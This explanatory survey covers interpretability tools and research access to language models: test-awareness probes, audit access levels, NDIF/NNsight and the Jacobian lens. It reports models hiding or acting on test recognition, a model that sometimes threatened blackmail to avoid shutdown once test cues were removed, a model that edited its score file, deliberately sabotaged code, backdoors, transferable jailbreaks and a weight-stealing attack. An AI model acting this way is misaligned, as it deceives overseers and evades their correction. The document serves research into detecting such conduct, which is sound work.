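Donnelly and colleagues used fine-tuning to try to make a model show when it recognizes a test without saying so. They trained Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on about 164,000 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol "§" to their answers whenever they believe they are in a test. They then trained it to leave both the symbol and any mention of tests out of its reasoning. When a system prompt told the model that it belonged to this family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but to only 5.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It also added the symbol in 14.8% of a sample of real users' conversations. Telling the model that it was in an evaluation raised the HarmBench figure to 94.3%, which suggests that the symbol does track the idea of a test.

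That training didn't require access to the model's internals, so researchers could in principle run the same experiment on a closed model through a flexible enough fine-tuning interface. But fine-tuning changes the model, and the changed model may recognise tests differently from the original.

**Reading activations.** Heidari and colleagues built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt like "You are talking to a real user" and one like "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They subtracted the real-user activations from the evaluator activations and averaged the differences to get a direction. A new prompt's score is the dot product of its activations with this direction. They measured the probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen test prompt as more test-like than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would give 0.5. At the best layer, the probe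 exceeded 0.7 in all six models.

This shows that the two kinds of prompt differ inside the models, but not that the models recognise a test, because benchmark questions also look different from ordinary conversation. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, argues that existing datasets rarely separate test recognition from format, and finds that the probes are highly sensitive to format. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes basic precautions, such as comparing the probe with a classifier that uses only prompt length and with a random direction in the same layer. These controls rule out the crudest explanations but not every difference in style. The scores that Heidari and colleagues obtained also correlated only weakly with what the models wrote, never above 0.19 in any model or layer.

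**Changing activations.** Heidari and colleagues then added the direction to the activations of four of the models while the models generated text. This raised the average score for expressed awareness by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Adding the direction can therefore make a model talk about being in a test, but this doesn't show that the model uses the direction that way when nobody intervenes. Adding it too strongly also broke some of the models. Qwen3-32B, for instance, sometimes returned nothing.

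Some tools for reading activations also need access to the network's weights and gradients. The Jacobian lens uses gradients to estimate which words an activation makes more likely later on. An activation oracle is a copy of the model retrained to answer questions in plain English about an activation inserted into it. Donnelly and colleagues tried both, along with ten probes, on the model they had trained to write "§". None of the tools could reliably predict when the symbol would appear. The researchers had built the tools on the model as it was before the extra training, so that the tools could not learn what the symbol meant, and this may have made them less accurate. Still, the model relied on fairly obvious cues, so this should have been an easy case.

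**Training data and checkpoints.** Olmo 3 is a fully open family, so Heidari and colleagues could repeat their measurements at four stages of training. The base model, which had only learned to predict text, already separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Training on example answers improved the separation, and later training changed it little. The probe's direction also changed little after the model was trained on example answers. Its cosine similarity between any two of the later stages was at least 0.998, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.72 (for the smaller model) and 0.83 (for the larger) between the base model and the later stages. A researcher could next search the training data for text about benchmarks and retrain a model without it to see whether the separation disappears.

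### Why developers restrict access

The most obvious reason is theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run it without paying for training and without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights Stability AI published. People used it to make sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse, and the company had no practical way to stop them.

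Even without a model's weights, competitors can learn from details of its design or train their own model to imitate its outputs. Raw reasoning is especially useful for such training. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) adds that an evaluator who works with several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The paper also considers deliberate misuse. Evaluators sometimes receive a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and a malicious evaluator could use it to plan a cyberattack.

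Training data and usage logs can contain personal information and private conversations, so opening them to researchers puts users' privacy at risk. Staff also have to spend time building the safeguards and supervising the researchers.

Even ordinary access can reveal more than a developer intended. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two of OpenAI's older commercial models for under $20, using only the outputs of its public interface. The attack works because a transformer's output probabilities carry some information about the matrix that produced them. The researchers had OpenAI's permission and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend it beyond one layer and no immediate practical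 use for that layer, but Charnock and colleagues cite the attack as a reason to treat log-probabilities as a security risk.

### The argument over black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that outside auditors need more than a system's text outputs. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They also can't examine the parts of a system separately, so they can't tell whether a chatbot's refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. A developer who knows the tests can train a model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on the model's own explanation of an answer either, because it may not match how the model reached that answer.

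Gradients make the search for failures much more efficient because software can use them to calculate which changes to an input are most likely to cause one. Some of the best attacks on closed models were also found this way. Researchers used gradients to find prompts that defeated an open model's safeguards, and the same prompts worked on GPT-4 and Claude 2. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have documentation, training data and internal test results, which they call outside-the-box access.

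They argue for interpretability partly with the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model tells conservative and liberal users what they want to hear. With only text, the auditor has to try many conversations and look for differences, but an auditor who also has the activations can train a classifier on them to tell the two kinds of user apart. If the classifier fails, the model probably can't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning is sound if the classifier would have found the information had it been there, but the experiment with the "§" symbol suggests that auditors can't assume this.

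*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any informative audit. This access lets auditors query an AI system as often as they like and see how it behaves. It provides concrete evidence about the particular system, works with any system design, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

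Many safety questions are about behaviour. The most direct evidence of whether a chatbot will give a stranger instructions for making a nerve agent is what it writes when a skilled tester tries to get those instructions. Finding the relevant chemistry in its activations would not show that it would provide them.

The two sides differ most over what a test reveals about untested situations. A black-box test accurately records what the system did with a given input, but the result is a poor guide to deployment if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite one study in which adding or removing reasoning about tests changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which it had at most a small effect on their answers. The case for white-box access is strongest when a model's behaviour might be misleading,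 but it depends on tools that have not yet proved reliable in such cases.

### Three levels for outside evaluations

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed defining it with three levels of access. The levels cover what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how long they have to study it.

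| Access level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Text and raw reasoning, checkpoints, a version without refusal training, the option to switch off filters | Minimal | At least 20 business days | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Adds log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model samples tokens, and the filters' responses | Substantial | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
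| AL3 | Adds full access to activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, and the filters themselves | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, particularly when the decision to release depends on the results |

Charnock and colleagues also think AL3 could be appropriate wherever privacy-preserving tools can reliably support white-box access. They say developers can clearly provide AL2 today. But AL2 would add little for mechanistic interpretability. Their general definition of grey-box access includes reading some activations, but their list of what AL2 includes does not, so an evaluator would need AL3 to run a probe.

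As far as Charnock and colleagues knew at the time of their proposal, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. Most of the evidence that such access helps came from open models. Practice fell short of AL1 in at least one respect, since two outside organisations had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short deadline can make deeper access almost useless, because evaluators need time to adapt their methods to an unfamiliar model.

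### Experiments on weights that never leave the host

Structured access lets researchers experiment on a model without giving them a copy. In Bau's description, a researcher writes code on an ordinary computer that specifies a prompt, the activations to save and any changes to make, such as replacing the output of one MLP. The host carries out those steps as it runs the model and returns only the results. Bau's National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) uses this arrangement for open models. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for cases where researchers can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy its parameters.

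A closed model would need stronger protection, and Bau suggests limiting how much data users can download. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the host allowed each researcher 100 megabytes a day, one person would need about 55 years to download the whole model. The same allowance would cover 5,000 activation vectors a day, each with 10,000 numbers, which is plenty for many experiments.

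A download limit would not protect secrets that take only a little data to reveal. A single activation vector from the residual stream reveals how wide the model is, and OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish that figure for its GPT-3.5 Turbo models. Casper and colleagues warn that some intermediate results, such as the products of weights and activations, could also help someone reconstruct the parameters. The host would therefore have to control what kinds of results it returns as well as how many. For the question about tests, it could compute the probe's direction itself and send back one score per prompt. Such rules would be harder to apply to some experiments, so Casper and colleagues propose a process in which the developer can object to a request and someone else settles the dispute.

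They also describe how researchers could prepare an experiment without access to the real model. The developer gives them full access to a mock version, they write and debug their code on it, and the developer then runs the finished code on the real model. For work that can't be done through an interface, researchers could use a secure room at the developer's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.

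Whoever runs the service also needs several machines' worth of specialised chips for a trillion-parameter model, and has to write software that can pause, record and change the computation. Bau suggests that a neutral organisation could host the model, because a company that builds on it may not want the model's developer to see the company's data and methods. The developer would have to trust that organisation with the weights. Casper and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will have strong incentives to limit what outsiders can do.

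## Choosing an open model and running experiments on it

A researcher who needs a model's activations and does not work for its developer almost always has to use an open model. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of notable open-weight models, lists 817. Larger open models behave more like commercial products, but they cost more to run and fewer people have studied them. The best choice is usually the smallest model that reliably shows the behaviour in question, so it makes sense to test for the behaviour with ordinary prompts before recording any activations.

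### Which model suits which question

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Pythia, a family of models from the non-profit group EleutherAI, take the least computing power to study. The smallest GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and runs on a laptop. Researchers have published features and circuits from these models for years, so a newcomer can check a new method against earlier results. Pythia also comes with its training data and 154 checkpoints for each model, so researchers can study how an ability develops during training. But GPT-2 and Pythia weren't trained to hold a conversation, refuse a request or reason at length, so they are a poor choice for studying those behaviours.

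Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss are much closer to commercial assistants. Many of these models come in two versions, a base model and a chat model with further training on conversations. A researcher can compare the two to see what the later training changed.

Olmo 3, from the non-profit institute Ai2, suits questions about where a model's behaviour came from. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) describes researchers who used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of benchmark questions can make a model's progress look greater than it is. They could not have looked for those copies with only the finished weights. Another team used Olmo 3 with infini-gram, a search engine for very large collections of text, to study how models reason about drug names.

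Few well-known models are this open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Some developers release some of their training data. NVIDIA, for example, provides much of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026).

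The largest open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4 series, are the closest to the frontier. They are worth the expense when smaller models do not show the behaviour being studied. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces a tool for experiments on very large models, cites a 2026 study that found evaluation awareness in Kimi K2.5 (a trillion parameters) and gaming of evaluations in GLM-5 (about 750 billion). The study did not find either in smaller models.

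Licences differ too. GPT-2, Pythia, gpt-oss, Olmo 3 and most of the Qwen3 models have permissive licences (versions of MIT or Apache 2.0), which let anyone use, change and redistribute the weights if they keep the licence notice. Llama 3.1 has Meta's own Community License, according to NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-405b-instruct*. It allows research and most commercial use, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needs separate permission, and anyone who releases a model built from Llama must put "Llama" at the start of its name. Gemma 3 has Google's own terms, which prohibit specific uses.

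Licence terms for the largest models vary by release. DeepSeek-R1 has the MIT licence, Kimi K2 has the same licence plus a condition for very large commercial products, and Interconnects lists GLM-5.3 under a licence of its own. These differences seldom matter for private experiments but can matter a lot to someone who wants to publish a modified model, so it is safest to read the licence file that comes with the weights. Developers also restrict some downloads. According to TransformerLens, a software library for interpretability, users need an access token from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to load Llama, Mistral or Gemma.

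### How far open models lag

The latest measure of the gap between open and closed models comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, published on December 3. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines several benchmarks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, scored 337, and Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, scored 368. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no open model had scored higher. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

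The lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

How far open models lag behind closed ones also depends on the skill. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months, using data on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag for hacking and related skills, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Barry's figure is therefore more relevant than the overall one to a researcher studying how models find software vulnerabilities. All of these comparisons leave out models that the leading labs have not released, so open models are probably further behind the best models in existence.

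### Memory and storage

A model needs at least as many bytes of memory as its number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes (16 bits) per parameter. Quantisation rounds the parameters so that each takes less space, often one byte or half a byte (4 bits).

The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone and the smallest number of 80-gigabyte chips that could hold them. The figure for Kimi K3's size comes from Tunguz, a technology investor.

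| Model | Parameters | Bytes per weight | Memory for weights | 80 GB chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 2 | 0.25 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | 11 |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 trillion | 0.5 | 500 GB | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of one large one, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the router might pick any of the experts for the next token.

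A model needs more memory than the table suggests because its activations also take up space. *vLLM-Lens* reports running GLM-5 at one byte per weight, or about 745 GB, on five machines with four H100 chips each. Those 20 chips have 1,600 GB of memory in total, over twice what the weights need. Kimi K2.5 ran on 16 chips, and once the hardware was in place, testing three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations took under four and a half minutes. If each chip cost $3 an hour to rent, 16 would cost $48 an hour.

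Activations can take up more disk space than the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each token position. Saving them after one layer for 100 million tokens, at two bytes each, takes about 819 GB. Saving them after all 32 layers takes about 26 TB. Training a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, can require that many tokens, so researchers often compute activations during training and discard them after use. A simple probe requires far less storage. For example, the activations from one layer at the last token of 10,000 prompts take up only 82 MB.

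### Capturing and changing activations with hooks

Most researchers run models in PyTorch, a library that builds a network out of nested modules, such as a layer, the MLP inside it and the matrices inside that. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to a module. PyTorch passes the module's input or output to this function whenever the module runs.

The function can capture the activations by saving a copy of them. It can also return different numbers, which every later step then uses. For example, a hook can ablate an MLP by replacing its output with zeros. The researcher has to remove the hook afterwards, or it will keep changing every run.

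Module names differ between models, so code written for one model often fails on another. TransformerLens solves this by using the same names for the same places in every model it supports. In its migration guide's examples, one call to "run_with_cache" runs a prompt and returns the logits and activations. The activations entry "blocks.0.hook_in" contains the residual stream as it enters the first layer.

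Until 2026 the library did this by reimplementing each kind of model in its own code. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, says this made support for new models lag behind the field, and that any difference from the original code could introduce bugs. Version 3.0, released in April, instead runs the original Hugging Face code and attaches the hooks through a small adapter. It supports 48 architectures, up from roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. At release, its new loading system did not yet support splitting a model over several chips with the library's old options, and Larson still had to test and document loading quantised models. Version 3.0 therefore suited small and mid-sized models best.

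The update also changed the activations that users get by default. Earlier versions simplified a model's weights when loading it, for instance by folding the rescaling steps into neighbouring matrices, which changes the activations but not the output probabilities. Version 3.0 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the simplification. A direction found with the old settings may therefore not work with the new ones.

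### Changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

NNsight is a library that lets a researcher write an experiment without attaching each hook by hand. It also lets the same code run on a laptop or on a remote machine. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, demonstrate it by changing three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B as the model completes "The truth is the". In the syntax of the current version of nnsight, the experiment looks like this:

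```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax(-1)))
```

The indented lines describe what should happen while the model runs. Python counts from zero, so "layers[16]" is the seventeenth layer. The matrix "down_proj" is the last one in the MLP, so its input is the neurons' activations. Each layer has 14,336 neurons. The line sets the activations of three of them to 10 at the last token position ("-1").

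The model then computes everything after that point from the changed values. The next line saves the logits, and the final line prints the token with the highest logit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues report that the model now continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

This experiment demonstrates how the software works and shows that the three neurons can change this answer, but it does not show that they represent falsehood. The value of 10 may be far above anything the neurons reach on ordinary text, and other neurons might have the same effect at that value. To support a claim about these three, a researcher would record their usual values, try many other prompts, and repeat the experiment with three randomly chosen neurons set to 10.

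### How the experiment reaches a shared model

When a model runs, its operations form a graph, with values flowing from one to the next. The researcher's code forms a second, much smaller graph that represents the experiment, which the paper calls an intervention graph. Two kinds of connection join the two graphs. A getter takes a value from the model into the experiment, and a setter puts a value from the experiment into the model. In the example, a getter takes the input of "down_proj", the experiment changes three entries, and a setter returns the result. Another getter then takes the logits, and the experiment marks them for saving.

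The combined graph cannot contain a loop. An experiment can use an activation from layer 5 to change layer 20, but it cannot use the result at layer 20 to change layer 5 in the same run, because the model has already computed layer 5. That requires running the model a second time.

A graph like this is small enough to send over the internet. With "remote=True", NNsight sends it to NDIF, Bau's hosting service for open models, which keeps large models loaded. NDIF returns only the values marked for saving, so it is best to do as much of the calculation as possible before saving. The example returns over 128,000 logits at each position, one for every token in the vocabulary, but the researcher needs only the token with the highest logit.

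Many people can use the same copy of a model because NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and doesn't let anyone alter the stored weights. A researcher can still test a weight change by changing the activations in a way that has the same effect.

Sending an experiment to NDIF and receiving the results adds a roughly constant delay, but the researcher does not have to load the model. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, NDIF was faster than loading and running a model on a dedicated machine when the model had 3 billion parameters or more. NDIF was also much faster for experiments than Petals, a system that spreads a model over volunteers' computers, because Petals has to send activations back to the researcher's computer to be changed, while NDIF changes them where the model is running.

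### What NDIF offers

NDIF's *Get Started* says the service is free and hosts several sizes of Llama 3.1 as well as DeepSeek-R1 models. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features gpt-oss-20B, the older GPT-J-6B and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other open models, including training checkpoints. The selection changes, and the service's status page lists the current models.

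NDIF's hardware limits how many large models can be available at once. A June 2026 copy of its *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six with four A40 chips each. It marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-R1 as "warm", which suggests that the two larger models are not always loaded. The eight H200s have 141 GB of memory each, or 1,128 GB in total. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 GB at two bytes per weight and DeepSeek-R1 needs 671 GB at one byte per weight, so the H200 machine could not hold both. Kimi K3 would not fit on that machine even at 4 bits per weight.

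NDIF is therefore most useful for large models from 2024 and early 2025. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, its computing resources are for educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can use the NNsight software on their own machines. NDIF also offers Workbench, a website for running experiments without writing code.

Researchers who have their own cluster and want to study the newest models may prefer vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool published by the UK government. It adds hooks to vLLM, a program designed to run models quickly. In its developers' test on a 30-billion-parameter model, it captured activations 8.1 times as fast as the standard Hugging Face software and 44.8 times as fast as TransformerLens. The developers had tuned the tool for the cluster they used, so the advantage may be smaller elsewhere. It can read and change only the residual stream,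 so it would need modification to run the three-neuron experiment. In a preliminary test, a newer version of NNsight was as fast as vLLM-Lens on one chip but 1.9 times slower on four.

### Published dictionaries

Training sparse autoencoders takes a lot of computing power, so it helps that some groups publish theirs. The most comprehensive collection for one family of models is probably *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). It includes dictionaries, the sets of features that autoencoders learn, for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It also includes transcoders, which learn to imitate an MLP using a small number of active features, and tools that follow features across several layers.

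Researchers can end up choosing a model because a dictionary is already available for it. Someone who wants to know whether a chat model has a feature for flattery can start right away with Gemma 3, but with a new model they might first have to spend weeks training autoencoders. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that every autoencoder trained on a base model has a counterpart adjusted for the chat model. Using the one that matches the model being studied is important because later training can change the activations. Google's *Gemma Scope 2* gives instructions for loading the dictionaries with SAELens, another open-source library.

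Neuronpedia is a website where visitors can explore features without programming. They can look up a feature and see the passages of text that activate it most strongly. The feature's label is a guess, often generated by a language model, at what those passages have in common. Labels are useful for finding hypotheses but do not test them. The site's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) demonstration focuses on safety-related features in the largest Gemma 3 chat model.

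### Common faults

Many misleading results come from setup mistakes, and one of the most common is using the wrong chat template. Developers train chat models on text with special markers at the start and end of each turn. If a researcher leaves these markers out, the model receives input of a kind that was rare or absent in its chat training, and it may stop behaving like an assistant. Adding the template twice, or adding a second start-of-text marker, can also change the activations.

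Even with the right template, the last token is usually part of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, not the last word of the question. A researcher who saves "the last token" from a chat model and a base model may therefore be comparing part of that marker with the end of the question. Software also adds filler tokens to short prompts so that it can process them alongside longer ones, and if the filler comes at the end, position "-1" is a filler token. The simplest check is to print the exact tokens and find the position that the code reads.

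**Quantisation** can also change a result. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so many weights that were slightly different become identical. The model's answers may hardly change, but a direction or dictionary computed from the 16-bit version may fit the quantised activations less well. Before relying on a quantised model, a researcher can run a few hundred prompts through both versions and compare the activations. This is less of a concern with models such as gpt-oss, whose original release from OpenAI already had most of its weights at about 4 bits.

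In a mixture-of-experts model, changing an activation in layer 5 may unintentionally cause the router in layer 6 to pick different experts. Any change in the answer could then come from the activation itself or from the switch of experts. Researchers can check for a switch by recording the router's choices with and without the change, and can separate the two effects by repeating the experiment with the choices held fixed. Removing an expert that the router did not pick has no effect on that prompt, even if the expert is essential for other prompts.

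New architectures can break tools that worked on older ones. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) records that explanations of two recent designs, sparse attention and gated residuals, were added to the gallery in August. An analysis that assumes each layer adds its output directly to the residual stream might give wrong answers for a model with gated residuals. It is easy to notice when a tool fails to load a model, but much harder to notice when it loads one incorrectly. Researchers can catch many of these errors by running a few prompts and checking that the tool produces the same logits as the developer's own code. TransformerLens now runs a similar check on each of its adapters.

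## Reading what a network represents

Once a model runs correctly, a researcher can save as many activations as storage allows, but these are numbers without labels. To check for a particular property, such as whether a city is in Texas, the researcher can train a probe to detect it. If they don't have a property in mind, they need a method for finding candidates.

| Method | What it gives | Cost | Typical failure |
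|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | A score for one property chosen in advance | Labelled examples and a few seconds of computing | Finds information that the model does not use |
| Logit lens | Words the activation would produce if the model stopped there | Almost nothing | Nonsense in early layers |
| Jacobian lens | Words the activation tends to make likelier later | Millions of gradient calculations, once per model | Misses concepts that have no one-token name |
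| Sparse autoencoder | A short list of active features | Training a second network on a great many activations | Features that come from the method, not the model |
| Natural-language decoder | A description or an answer in words | Retraining a language model | A fluent answer that is wrong |
| Single neurons | The neurons that are most active | Nothing to train, but very many neurons to label | Too many neurons to explain a behaviour |

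### Linear probes

A linear probe takes an activation vector h and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the direction w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for examples that have the property and close to 0 for the rest. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, so training a probe on it means fitting only 4,097 numbers, which a laptop can do in seconds once the activations are on disk.

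Even a linear probe can fit noise. In 4,096 dimensions, it can perfectly separate almost any 4,097 examples, whatever their labels, so a perfect score on 1,000 training prompts is not evidence that the network represents the property being probed. Accuracy on new prompts is better evidence, but a probe can do well on those by memorising words. If "Dallas" and "Houston" were labelled "Texas" in training, the probe may only be recognising those two names when they appear in new prompts.

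A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. The researcher gives each city a random label, keeps the same label wherever that city appears, and trains a second probe to predict it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the network is not expected to represent them, so any success comes from memorising. Suppose the original probe predicts which state a city is in with 95% accuracy. That is weak evidence that the network represents the state if the control probe scores 92%, but a control score of 55% would show that the state is much easier to read from the activations than an arbitrary label. Researchers call the difference between the two probes' scores selectivity. They can also test the original probe on cities that were not in its training data.

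A probe that passes these tests still shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change it and see whether the output changes.

A probe can fail even when the information is present. Suppose a model represents two features as the entries of a vector (x, y), and a researcher probes for whether exactly one of them is active. The positive cases are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the negative cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so a linear probe fails. A probe with a hidden layer could separate them, but a more powerful probe is also better at memorising and can compute features that the model never computed.

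### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix, W_U, only after the last layer. The logit lens applies it early, to the activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ:

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. On the Dallas prompt, a researcher might see "Texas" near the top of the list in the middle layers and "Austin" near the end. This takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer, so it is sensible to try first.

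The logit lens assumes that a direction means the same thing in every layer. Suppose layer 10 represents Texas as (1, 0) and later layers turn that into (0, 1), which W_U converts to "Texas". If W_U converts (1, 0) to "banana", the logit lens at layer 10 will return "banana". One remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, calculates the correction from the network's own gradients. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. A Jacobian is a matrix of gradients, one for each pairing of an input with an output. For each layer they compute

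J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers every position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts. The readout is then

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the small example, J_ℓ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the readout is "Texas".

The averaging separates an activation's usual effect on what the model says from its effect in one prompt. If a prompt asks how many legs a web-spinning animal has, the activation for "spider" makes "8" more likely. It doesn't do this in most other prompts, so the average mostly removes "8" and leaves "spider".

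Computing J_ℓ directly takes one pass of gradient calculations per dimension per prompt, or about 4.1 million passes for Llama 3.1 8B. The result is one matrix of about 34 MB per layer, which other researchers can reuse.

Each J-lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic lens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to name. In roughly the first third of the model, the readouts are mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that very noisy gradients at some positions also corrupt the average. Their J++ lens groups similar activations, computes a Jacobian for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts. In their tests, it was more reliable at revealing intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) explains many more variants and recommends a benchmark for comparing them.

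### The J-space experiments

Gurnee and colleagues use "J-space" for the part of the activations that can be accounted for by adding together positive amounts of a few J-lens directions. They argue that it works like the global workspace in an influential theory of the brain. In that theory, many specialised processes run separately and unconsciously, and information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small shared workspace that the other processes can read.

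In one experiment summarised in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and then name it. Before Claude answered "soccer", the top word in the J-lens readout was "Soccer". The readout could have been a by-product of a decision made elsewhere, so the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction in the activations with the "Rugby" direction at the same strength. Claude then said it had been thinking of rugby.

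The same kind of swap worked on intermediate steps. When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to four questions, about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. This suggests that all four computations use the same representation.

Instructions also affected the J-space. The researchers told Claude to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying out a sentence about a painting. The readout contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though Claude wrote only the copied sentence. When they told Claude not to think about a concept, the concept was less active than when they told Claude to think about it, but much more active than when they never mentioned it.

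The J-space holds only a few dozen concepts at any moment and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted its most active contents at every position, Claude still wrote fluently, classified sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its multi-step reasoning fell to almost nothing, and it became worse at summaries and rhyming poems than a much smaller, undamaged model. This is a single dissociation, so it is open to the objection neuropsychologists raise about brain lesions, which is that multi-step reasoning may just be more fragile than the abilities that survived.

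A swap avoids that problem because it leaves the model's abilities intact. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then said the language was French, and when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to, so the model evidently has information about the language outside the J-space and uses it for writing.

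Anthropic has also used the lens in safety tests. In one staged scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads emails revealing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never attempts blackmail, but the readout contains "fake" and "fictional" before it has written anything. When the researchers removed these and similar directions, the model sometimes did threaten blackmail. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising a test. That is plausible, but removing several directions could also have disturbed the model in other ways. A comparison with equally large random removals would help distinguish between these explanations.

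In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens's readout. Colleagues had trained another model in a way that led it to write sabotaged code, and its readout included "secretly" and "fraud" even on ordinary coding requests. The researchers already knew about the misconduct in both cases, so these examples don't show how often the lens would miss misconduct or raise a false alarm.

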